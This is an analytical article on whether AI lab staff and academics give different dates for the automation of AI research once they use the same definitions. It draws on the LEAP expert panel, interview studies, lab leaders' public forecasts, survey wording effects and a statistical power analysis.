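# Do AI lab staff and academics still disagree about when AI research will be automated once they share the same definitions?

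## The timing gap and its possible causes

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work people now do to build better AI: choosing what to study, designing experiments, writing and running the code, and judging the results. People at the leading AI companies are usually said to expect this to happen years earlier than university researchers do. Some of that difference may come from wording, because some people take the phrase to mean a very good assistant and others a lab with no human researchers. Would the two groups still give different dates if they were forecasting the same event?

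AI lab staff and academics probably still disagree when they share the same definitions, though the gap is likely to be considerably smaller than the one people usually quote. No known study has asked large samples of both company researchers and machine-learning academics about a single, precisely defined research-automation milestone, and the closest evidence is mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports no systematic differences between the expert groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey in which everyone answers the same detailed questions.

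### The event and the forecasters

Research automation comes in degrees. Seventeen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles whole sub-tasks while people set the direction, and eventually runs complete research cycles alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the far end of that path, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help.

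AI research in industry is now partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) for every day of human work. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Two well-informed people could accept all of these figures and still give different answers about when AI research will be automated, because one might say it is already happening while the other says it is ten years away.

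The timing gap is the difference between the dates by which lab staff and academics expect AI research to be automated. "Lab staff" here means research and engineering employees of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Field and colleagues count five such companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their chief executives, or "lab leaders", belong in a separate group because they speak for their companies to investors, customers and governments. "Academics" are university researchers, whose expertise varies. A machine-learning researcher knows the work that AI would have to take over, while an economist knows more about how quickly organisations change once a technology exists. People also move between companies and universities. Four of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees had left frontier companies, and five of the nine academics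 were doctoral students, some of whom may later join one.

Forecasters state their expectations as either a median date or a probability. A person's median date is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when everyone's dates are put in order, so a few people who say "never" or "next year" barely change it. A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a fixed year. For example, the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Both kinds of forecast are points on the same curve, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year and crosses 50% at the median date. One point doesn't determine the rest of the curve, so someone who says 23% by 2030 might reach 50% in 2034 or in 2060. A statement that something "could" happen by a certain year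 is not a median, because a speaker can honestly say it while believing the chance is only 10%.

### The comparison people usually quote

The familiar version of the gap is between the dates lab leaders give publicly and those in surveys of researchers or other experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented LEAP's first results, it collected lab leaders' statements from December 2024 to August 2025, summarised them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and compared them with its panel's slower forecasts.

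*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Some credible forecasters, including lab leaders, expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of published AI researchers that the review covers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

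The 19-year gap between 2028 and 2047 is a poor measure of disagreement between lab staff and academics. The comparison uses lab leaders rather than lab staff, and people who publish AI papers, who include company researchers as well as academics. LEAP has a similar problem, because about 20 of its roughly 340 experts work for leading AI companies, including some whose leaders are on the other side of the comparison. The two dates also refer to different events. An AI system could take over AI research, which is one occupation, without outperforming humans at every task.

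Part of the gap may also come from when people answered. The AI researchers answered in 2023, and their median date for AI outperforming humans was already 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. A chief executive speaking in late 2026 has seen three more years of progress. The comparison supports only the fairly narrow claim that lab leaders, speaking in public, name much earlier dates than the typical published researcher did in 2023. It doesn't show what the leaders' employees believe.

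Most public evidence about employees' views comes from individuals who chose to speak. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that one of them, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects superhuman AI by the end of 2027, as early as any date lab leaders now give. But an employee whose forecast makes the news was not randomly selected from the staff, and "superhuman AI" is a different event from automated AI research.

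### Lab leaders' dates in late 2026

Lab leaders have changed their forecasts since the Forecasting Research Institute collected their statements. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), gives his later forecasts as three to five years in June 2026 and two to three years in October, which means 2028 or 2029. The middle of his range moved about four years earlier in 14 months. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is slightly easier to build.

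OpenAI is unusual in having a date for research automation itself, March 2028. The date comes from a 2025 livestream in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made what The Information called a very specific prediction: AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

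It is less clear what OpenAI aims to have by March 2028. OpenAI writes of an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The company's June plan was more modest, according to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In that account, AI systems may be doing a considerable share of the research alongside OpenAI's own researchers by March 2028. All three descriptions keep people involved in the research, so the date is not a forecast of full automation. It is also a target, and a company can set a target that it expects to miss.

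Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away, which would be early 2028. By September he was writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he then proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This makes any date he gives harder to interpret. Someone campaigning to delay an event has to forecast both the technology and the campaign's success, and listeners cannot tell which of the two a date reflects.

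Anthropic's timeline of AI development dates the final stage, in which AI builds and trains its successors, only as "20XX?". Yet the company told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible reason for the speed-up. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because a laboratory could double its pace while people still chose every project.

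### Four candidate causes

If lab staff and academics give different dates when asked without precise definitions, the gap has four main possible causes, and more than one may apply.

- The groups may have different definitions in mind. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, whereas a stricter definition they cite requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company.
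- Lab staff may have better information, since they work with unreleased models and see results before outsiders do.
- They may forecast by a different method. Given identical facts, one person extends the recent trend and another starts from the long record of AI predictions that failed.
- Incentives and selection may push the groups apart. Companies raise money on the promise of fast progress, academic culture rewards scepticism, and people who already expect fast progress are more likely to join a lab.

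A shared definition can remove only the first of these causes, and it must be operational, meaning exact enough that two people could check independently whether the event has happened. The residual gap is the part of the timing gap that remains when both groups forecast the same operationally defined event. Information, method, incentives and selection must together account for it.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is good evidence that individuals still disagree, but much weaker evidence of a remaining gap between lab staff and academics, since two groups can each contain the full range of opinion and still have the same median.

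### How much of the gap survives

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the question more exact. Suppose lab staff and academics first say when AI research will be automated, each using their own definition, and then answer again using a shared one.

| Invented example | Lab staff | Academics | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own meanings | 2029 | 2041 | 12 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5 |
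| Shared definition | 2030 | 2035 | 5 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 |

When both groups use the same definitions, the gap falls from 12 years to 5, so 42% of it remains. The other 58% came from the groups picturing different events. Most of the change came from academics, whose date moved six years earlier, while lab staff's date moved one year later.

Counting in years treats every year alike, which is debatable. Whether an event is 3 or 8 years away matters a great deal to anyone making plans, and whether it is 33 or 38 years away matters much less. The alternative is to compare waiting times. Under their own meanings the academics expect to wait five times as long as the lab staff, and under the shared definition 2.25 times as long. Full agreement would be a ratio of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, logarithms turn these ratios into distances from agreement. The surviving share is then

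log 2.25 ÷ log 5 = 0.81 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.50,

or about 50%. (The figures shown are natural logarithms, but any base gives the same share.)

Subtracting the dates and taking the ratio of waiting times give nearly the same result here, but the two measures can differ. If the shared definition were so demanding that lab staff said 2036 and academics said 2048, the gap would still be 12 years, so by subtraction all of it would remain. The ratio of waiting times would have dropped to 2.2, and by that measure only 49% of the gap would remain. A shared definition can also widen the gap. If academics had been thinking of a useful assistant and lab staff of a fully automated laboratory, a strict definition would make the academics' date later and leave the lab staff's unchanged.

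Both measures need median dates. A study that collects only probabilities for a fixed year gives the residual gap in percentage points, and converting that gap into years requires the rest of each group's probability curve.

The subtraction also assumes that the same people answer in both rounds, which rarely happens in real studies. If different people answer under the shared definition, a change in who took part can look like an effect of wording. This is a serious worry with small groups of volunteers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted, and those willing to spend up to an hour discussing self-improving AI may think differently from their colleagues. Asking each person both questions has its own drawback, since people may keep their second answer close to their first. A researcher could avoid that by splitting each group at random and giving each half one version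 of the question, but would need a larger sample.

Both rounds also have to take place at about the same time. Hassabis's forecast moved by around four years in 14 months, nearly as much as the residual gap in the invented example. If one round were held in 2025 and the other in late 2026, nobody could separate the effect of the definition from that of news between the rounds.

The last condition is that both groups interpret the shared definition the same way. If it says "with little human input", lab staff who already supervise several agents at once may think this allows a daily check, while academics may think it means no people at all. The groups would then still be forecasting different events, and anyone who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly attribute the difference to information or incentives. Errors of this kind can be large. Sarma and colleagues note that in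 the survey of AI authors, changing how the question was framed could move the answers by 10 to 15 years under the same definition.

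## What a shared operational definition has to fix

A shared definition of when AI can do the work of an AI researcher has to specify which parts of the work count and whether AI must match a typical researcher or the best one. It also has to specify how often the AI may fail, how much it may cost, whether a laboratory has to be using it, who will decide that it has happened, and by when. If a definition leaves any of these seven points open, forecasters fill it in for themselves, and two forecasts that seem to disagree may be about different events.

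### The seven components

The most important thing for the definition to fix is probably which tasks count as research. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Someone who thinks of research as writing code and running experiments will therefore tend to give an earlier date than someone who also includes choosing the experiments. The definition also has to fix what share of the tasks AI must do. The hardest tasks will be automated last, so "all tasks" may come much later than "90% of tasks".

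A definition that compares AI with human researchers needs to specify both a skill level and a year. AI could match the median researcher well before it matches the best one. If working with AI makes researchers better, the standard also rises over time, so a system that beats the researchers of 2025 might not beat the AI-assisted researchers of 2035.

Small differences in reliability become large over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps and every one must succeed. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, a system that completes 99% of its steps finishes the project about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and one that completes 95% finishes it about 36% of the time. A forecaster who imagines a person checking each step can accept the 95% system, which would be too unreliable for a forecaster who imagines no supervision.

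A shared definition has to specify whether AI must do the research below a certain cost. A company might pay a hundred times a researcher's salary to show that AI can complete a project, but it is unlikely to staff a laboratory at that price. The demonstration would meet a definition with no cost limit, perhaps years before the price fell far enough to meet one with a limit.

Capability can also come long before use. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. By that rule, a research task could be feasible for AI before anyone had built the system. An economist thinking about when companies will reorganise their research would give a later date than a machine-learning researcher thinking about feasibility, even if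 they agreed about the technology. Access matters too, because 17 of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for themselves. If the definition includes only commercial products, a lab could run without human researchers and AI research would still not count as automated.

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how much depends on who judges a result and by what deadline. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Alpöge found it with the company's AI, and software has checked every step. The Clay institute offers $1 million for a solution, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that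 the institute is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute's rules also require a wait of at least two years after publication, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland points out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but the Clay institute cannot award the prize before late 2028. Two forecasters who expected exactly the same mathematics could therefore have given different dates, 2026 for the proof and 2029 for the prize. A deadline at the end of 2027 would make one of them right and the other wrong.

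### Two questions to the same experts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the arrival of AGI and progress on much narrower software tasks. The software question uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The table gives both questions as the Forecasting Research Institute summarises them in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

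| Component | AGI | Eight-hour software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more |
| Human standard | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 performance | None for quality; experts' working time sets the length of the tasks |
| Reliability | No stated success rate | 80% success |
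| Cost | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | No stated limit |
| Capability or use | A commercially available system, whether or not employers adopt it | Performance in a test |
| Judge | More than half of LEAP's panellists | METR's time-horizon benchmark |
| Deadline | Before 2100, and if so, in which year | The year by which success is as likely as not |

The median expert gave 2030 for the software tasks. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028 and 2047 respectively.

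The AGI date is a conditional forecast that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, and a straight line between those points crosses 62.5% in about 2057. This figure is rough because the medians may come from different people, but it suggests that the like-for-like difference between the two questions is closer to 27 years than to 20.

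That difference is larger than the 19 years between 2028, the date some lab leaders give, and 2047, the date the surveyed AI authors gave. But the same panel answered both questions in the same few weeks, so private information, incentives and selection cannot explain it. If lab staff had answered only the software question and academics only the AGI question, the two groups would have seemed to disagree hugely even if they agreed about everything.

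The experts' answers are consistent. An AI system can complete most day-long programming tasks and still do badly at law, management or teaching, and the AGI definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that AI takes longest to master. It is much harder to tell which component explains the 20-year difference. The breadth of the tasks is the most obvious explanation, but the two questions differ in all seven components. The choice of judge, for example, might add several years if panellists are slow to concede that AGI has arrived. To measure each component's effect, the institute would have to change one component at a time and put each version to a random part of the panel.

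Neither date is a forecast of when AI research will be automated. AI research includes much more than software tasks with a clear measure of success, which suggests it will be automated after 2030. It is also a single occupation, which suggests it will be automated before AGI. However, LEAP's definition of AGI allows AI to fail at 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and for AI researchers that 10% could include deciding what to study, so AI research could be fully automated only after AGI.

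Even the institute's summary defines the event in two ways. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is a higher bar than reaching the 90th percentile, but doing so on a vast majority of all tasks is a lower bar than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, so someone who read only the footnote would be thinking of a different system.

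### Tasks and occupations

Wording had an even larger effect in the 2023 survey of AI authors. Grace and colleagues, who ran it, asked one random subset of the 2,778 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another subset when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

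The dates are 69 years apart, which is surprising because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could already do every occupation, or would be very close to it. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

They don't know why, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only those asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People may well give a later date for the automation of all jobs after picturing one that seems to need a human.

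The form of the answer had a large effect too. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed times ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, even though the definition was identical. Comparing lab staff and academics therefore requires a shared answer format as well as a shared definition.

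The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the effects of wording still matter. Random subsets of a large sample saw different wordings, so differences in knowledge or incentives could not plausibly explain the effects.

### Two definitions of AI that automates research

Definitions of research automation are usually much looser than LEAP's definition of AGI. Field and colleagues' definition requires only that AI can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. They also cite a stricter one by Eth, which requires AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company.

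The event has arguably happened under the first definition, since OpenAI's agents were contributing about three days of work for every human day by August 2026, and it would be odd to call that meaningless. It hasn't happened under Eth's definition, because people at OpenAI still set the priorities and often have to intervene. "Any" has to mean "every" in Eth's definition, so a system that could replace most programmers but not the person who chooses the projects wouldn't meet it. Eth's wording is clearer about the tasks and the human standard, but it has no cost limit, success rate or judge. People could still disagree about whether the event has happened if a substitute costs ten times as much as the worker.

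The interviewees had very different ideas of what would count as automating AI research. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, and others proposed the point at which laboratories no longer needed researchers. A laboratory could reach the 10,000-line milestone years before it stopped needing researchers.

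Field and colleagues chose the broad wording to avoid leading people towards one scenario. That was sensible for interviews about how researchers imagine the future, but it makes the interviews weaker evidence that the two groups would still disagree if they shared the same definitions. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field. A company researcher who expects AI to take over most programming could share that doubt and still appear to disagree with the student.

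Forecasters can also define automation by its effects. METR (2025) did this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which measured the pace of progress in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

### Different readings of the same words

People who are given the same wording may still interpret it differently. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

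Some of that disagreement was about the word "substantially". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work by humans and AI, while people with low forecasts tended to read the word narrowly. The panellists' rule, printed in full in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), required a majority of five specialist mathematicians to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The broad reading is hard to reconcile with that rule, but many forecasters seem to have answered the headline question without applying the rule.

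It is unclear how much of the spread came from these readings. High and low forecasters also disagreed about whether the AI methods of the time could produce deep new concepts and whether success in mathematics competitions was relevant. Forecasters who already expected rapid progress may have found the generous reading more natural. In that case, correcting their reading might barely change their forecasts.

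The rule about the judge is also ambiguous. The question resolves "yes" if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Mayland took this to mean that the institute's full conditions must be met, including the two-year wait, and so gave only 2% for 2027. Another careful reader could argue that a public statement by the institute about the Riemann proof is enough. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and this one had more detailed criteria than most.

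Panellists also disagreed about what other LEAP questions meant. Those with high forecasts for sales of "AI-discovered" drugs usually understood the term broadly, while those with low forecasts wondered whether older statistical tools would count. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI teaching tools in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

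The most instructive case is LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030, which fixed an unusual number of components. Panellists had to consider capability, not adoption. The AI had to be about as reliable as a suitable professional, and its computing cost could not exceed that professional's 2025 salary. The LEAP panel itself would choose the best-matching scenario in December 2030, and panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The institute at first wrongly reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the scenario would happen.

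*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared this to an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A blogger who writes as titotal then worked through the consequences and persuaded the institute, which had corrected its wording by 2 December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

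A small example with invented numbers makes the problem clear. If *p* is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share who would choose it even if it didn't, then the expected share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose two forecasters both set *a* at 80%. The first thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and that hardly anyone would choose it wrongly, so *b* is 4%. The expected share is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 23%. The second thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance but that the panel is easily impressed, so *b* is 20%. The expected share is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23%. They give the same answer even though the first thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the second does.

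Many panellists probably didn't reason like this. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others the expected share, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% average measures. If lab staff and academics gave different answers to this question, the difference could reflect their views of AI, their views of the panel or how closely they read the instructions.

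The institute had a reasonable purpose in asking forecasters to predict a panel vote. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the vote gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. The institute also argued that its main findings rest on many other questions, which titotal accepts. But it could ask forecasters directly what they believe as well. Titotal suggests asking people first for their own probability of each scenario and then for their prediction of the vote, so that researchers can separate the two answers.

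The scenarios also bundle many abilities. In the rapid one, autonomous researchers do years of work in months or less, and robots can repair the plumbing in any home. Someone who expects automated research by 2030 but clumsy robots has no obvious scenario to choose. People also disagreed about the slow scenario, the lowest on the scale. Bouchard, in a comment on titotal's post, put the chance of AI reaching its abilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand, while one of the survey's designers said that some people thought AI had already reached them.

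### The cost of being exact

A survey can avoid such arguments by asking only about things that anyone can measure. LEAP did this in late 2025 when it asked about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists' forecasts of the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, the share of large technology companies' new hires who have at most a year's experience, and AI companies' market value per employee.

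These quantities are unambiguous but only loosely connected with automated research. Junior hiring can fall because of a weak economy, and company valuations can rise in a bubble. The programming score is more closely related to automated research but can still mislead. Soon after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The institute inferred that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on its post was more cautious, noting that 33% meant solving only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

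A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues described the same difficulty with "red lines", thresholds meant to trigger a response from governments or companies: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that people are worried about. Some tests could measure research automation fairly directly. For example, a company could withdraw its researchers from a random half of its projects for six months and ask outside reviewers to guess from the results which half had no people. But this would be expensive, only the company could run it, and outsiders would have to trust that nobody had secretly helped with the unstaffed projects.

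An exact milestone can also hide a disagreement. The research group Epoch AI found that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to forecast higher benchmark scores. But some people expect human-level AI to take decades mainly because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Lab staff and academics could therefore predict the same score for the same year and still disagree by decades about when AI will do the work of a researcher.

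## Forecasts from panels that asked both groups the same questions

People in the AI industry and academic computer scientists give similar forecasts when a panel asks them the same questions, but the evidence about lab staff is weak. In LEAP, the largest of these panels, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers "largely predict similar futures". However, only 20 of the 339 experts worked for leading AI companies, and the group comparisons combined those 20 with 56 other people from industry. These comparisons could have missed quite a large gap between lab staff and academics.

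### Who answered

The LEAP panel will run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The experts in its first three surveys, all in 2025, included 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

The computer scientists are a reasonable stand-in for machine-learning academics. The institute looked for highly cited authors and for people whose papers had earned top ratings at the main machine-learning conferences. Forty-one of the 76 were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. The rest included doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, and people at research institutes outside universities.

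The industry group represents lab staff much less well. Twenty of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so fewer than 20 may have worked for companies that build frontier models. Another 21 worked for other large model developers or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading language models. The remaining 35 joined the group in other ways, such as through another panellist's recommendation.

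The institute sorted people by their current employer, so a famous academic who had moved to a lab counted as industry. This may help explain why the industry members had a median of 9,100 citations, against 7,100 for the computer scientists, although the institute had citation data for only 59% of the industry group. Many of the industry members probably trained in the same departments as the professors and still read the same papers. A typical engineer at a frontier company might answer differently.

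LEAP's experts also put more work into their answers than most survey respondents do. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys and gives prizes for accuracy, which should discourage them from using their answers to make a point.

LEAP gives all panellists the same background data as well as the same resolution criteria. When it asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it showed them a current figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version suggested about 4%. The median expert forecast 18%. If lab staff would otherwise have started from 5% and academics from 1%, the shared figure would have brought their answers closer together. LEAP therefore removes some differences in information as well as in definition, so the gap it measures may be smaller than the one that would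 remain if the two groups shared only definitions.

### The 408 comparisons

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions whose answers could be clearly ranked from slower to faster AI progress. Most questions asked about several dates. Many also asked for a low, middle and high estimate, meaning the values that the forecaster thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Together the questions produced 68 forecasts. The four expert groups form six pairs, so there were 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons.

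For each comparison, they used a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. They counted a difference as statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time between groups with identical views. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant, compared with the roughly 20 expected by chance if no groups differed.

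Murphy and colleagues described this as similar to what chance would produce. They concluded that the result "raises questions about popular narratives" in which economists are sceptical of AI progress and AI companies' employees are optimistic. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. On the question about working hours, a quarter forecast 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more. But knowing a panellist's profession was little help in predicting whether their forecast would be high or low.

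Taken at face value, the count of 32 is mild evidence that some groups do differ. If the 408 comparisons were independent, chance alone would usually produce a count within about four of 20, and would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred tries.

But the comparisons are far from independent. Six of the 68 forecasts are about driverless taxis, and someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too. Another nine are about sales of AI-discovered drugs. If economists alone had unusual views about drugs, they could differ from the other three groups on all nine, and that single disagreement would produce 27 significant results. The 32 results could easily be due to chance, or they could come from one or two real differences that have nothing to do with lab staff.

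The overall figure of 7.8% also doesn't show how often computer scientists and industry professionals disagreed, which is the comparison that matters most here. Only 68 of the 408 comparisons were between these two groups. They could have differed significantly on anywhere from none to 47% of those, depending on how many of the 32 significant results were among them.

Another problem is that none of the 14 questions was about when AI research would be automated. Several were about adoption or investment, such as how much electricity AI will use and how many adults will use it for companionship. A researcher at OpenAI has no obvious advantage over a professor in predicting how quickly regulators will approve drugs, and the two could agree about that but disagree completely about when AI research will be automated.

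The closest match was the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, since its rapid scenario included autonomous AI researchers. Murphy and colleagues used only the answers about that scenario, so the question contributed one of the 68 forecasts. As titotal pointed out, it asked panellists to predict a vote rather than give their own probability.

### How large a gap the test could miss

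A non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups agree unless the test was likely to detect a difference. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between expert groups had less statistical power than those using the whole panel.

They measured the size of a difference between two groups with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random person from the first group gives a higher forecast than a random person from the second, minus the chance that the first person's forecast is lower. It is 0 if neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and 1 if everyone in the first group gives a higher forecast than everyone in the second.

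LEAP's question about driverless taxis illustrates the scale. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. The Cliff's delta between the two groups was 0.26. The median superforecaster expected 8%, and the delta between experts and superforecasters was 0.37.

Now suppose that each group's answers follow a bell curve of the same width, with one curve shifted above the other. If the groups have *m* and *n* members, the smallest shift that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is roughly

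shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*),

measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To convert the shift into Cliff's delta, use

delta = 2Φ(shift ÷ √2) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 76 people in each group, the shift is 0.45 standard deviations and the delta is 0.25. (A Mann-Whitney test needs samples about 5% larger than this formula implies, which barely changes the results.)

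| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest delta with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All industry professionals and all computer scientists | 76 and 76 | 0.25 |
| The same groups in LEAP's second survey | 57 and 63 | 0.28 |
| Employees of leading AI companies and professors | 20 and 41 | 0.41 |
| A study large enough to detect a delta of 0.2 | about 125 and 125 | 0.20 |

The second row is there because 76 is the number of people who completed at least one of the three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists answered the second survey.

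The third row describes a comparison between lab staff and professors that Murphy and colleagues didn't report, and which would have had low statistical power. If the two groups had differed as much as experts and the public did on driverless taxis, the difference would have been statistically significant only about 40% of the time. Reliably detecting a delta of 0.2 would require about six times as many lab staff and three times as many professors.

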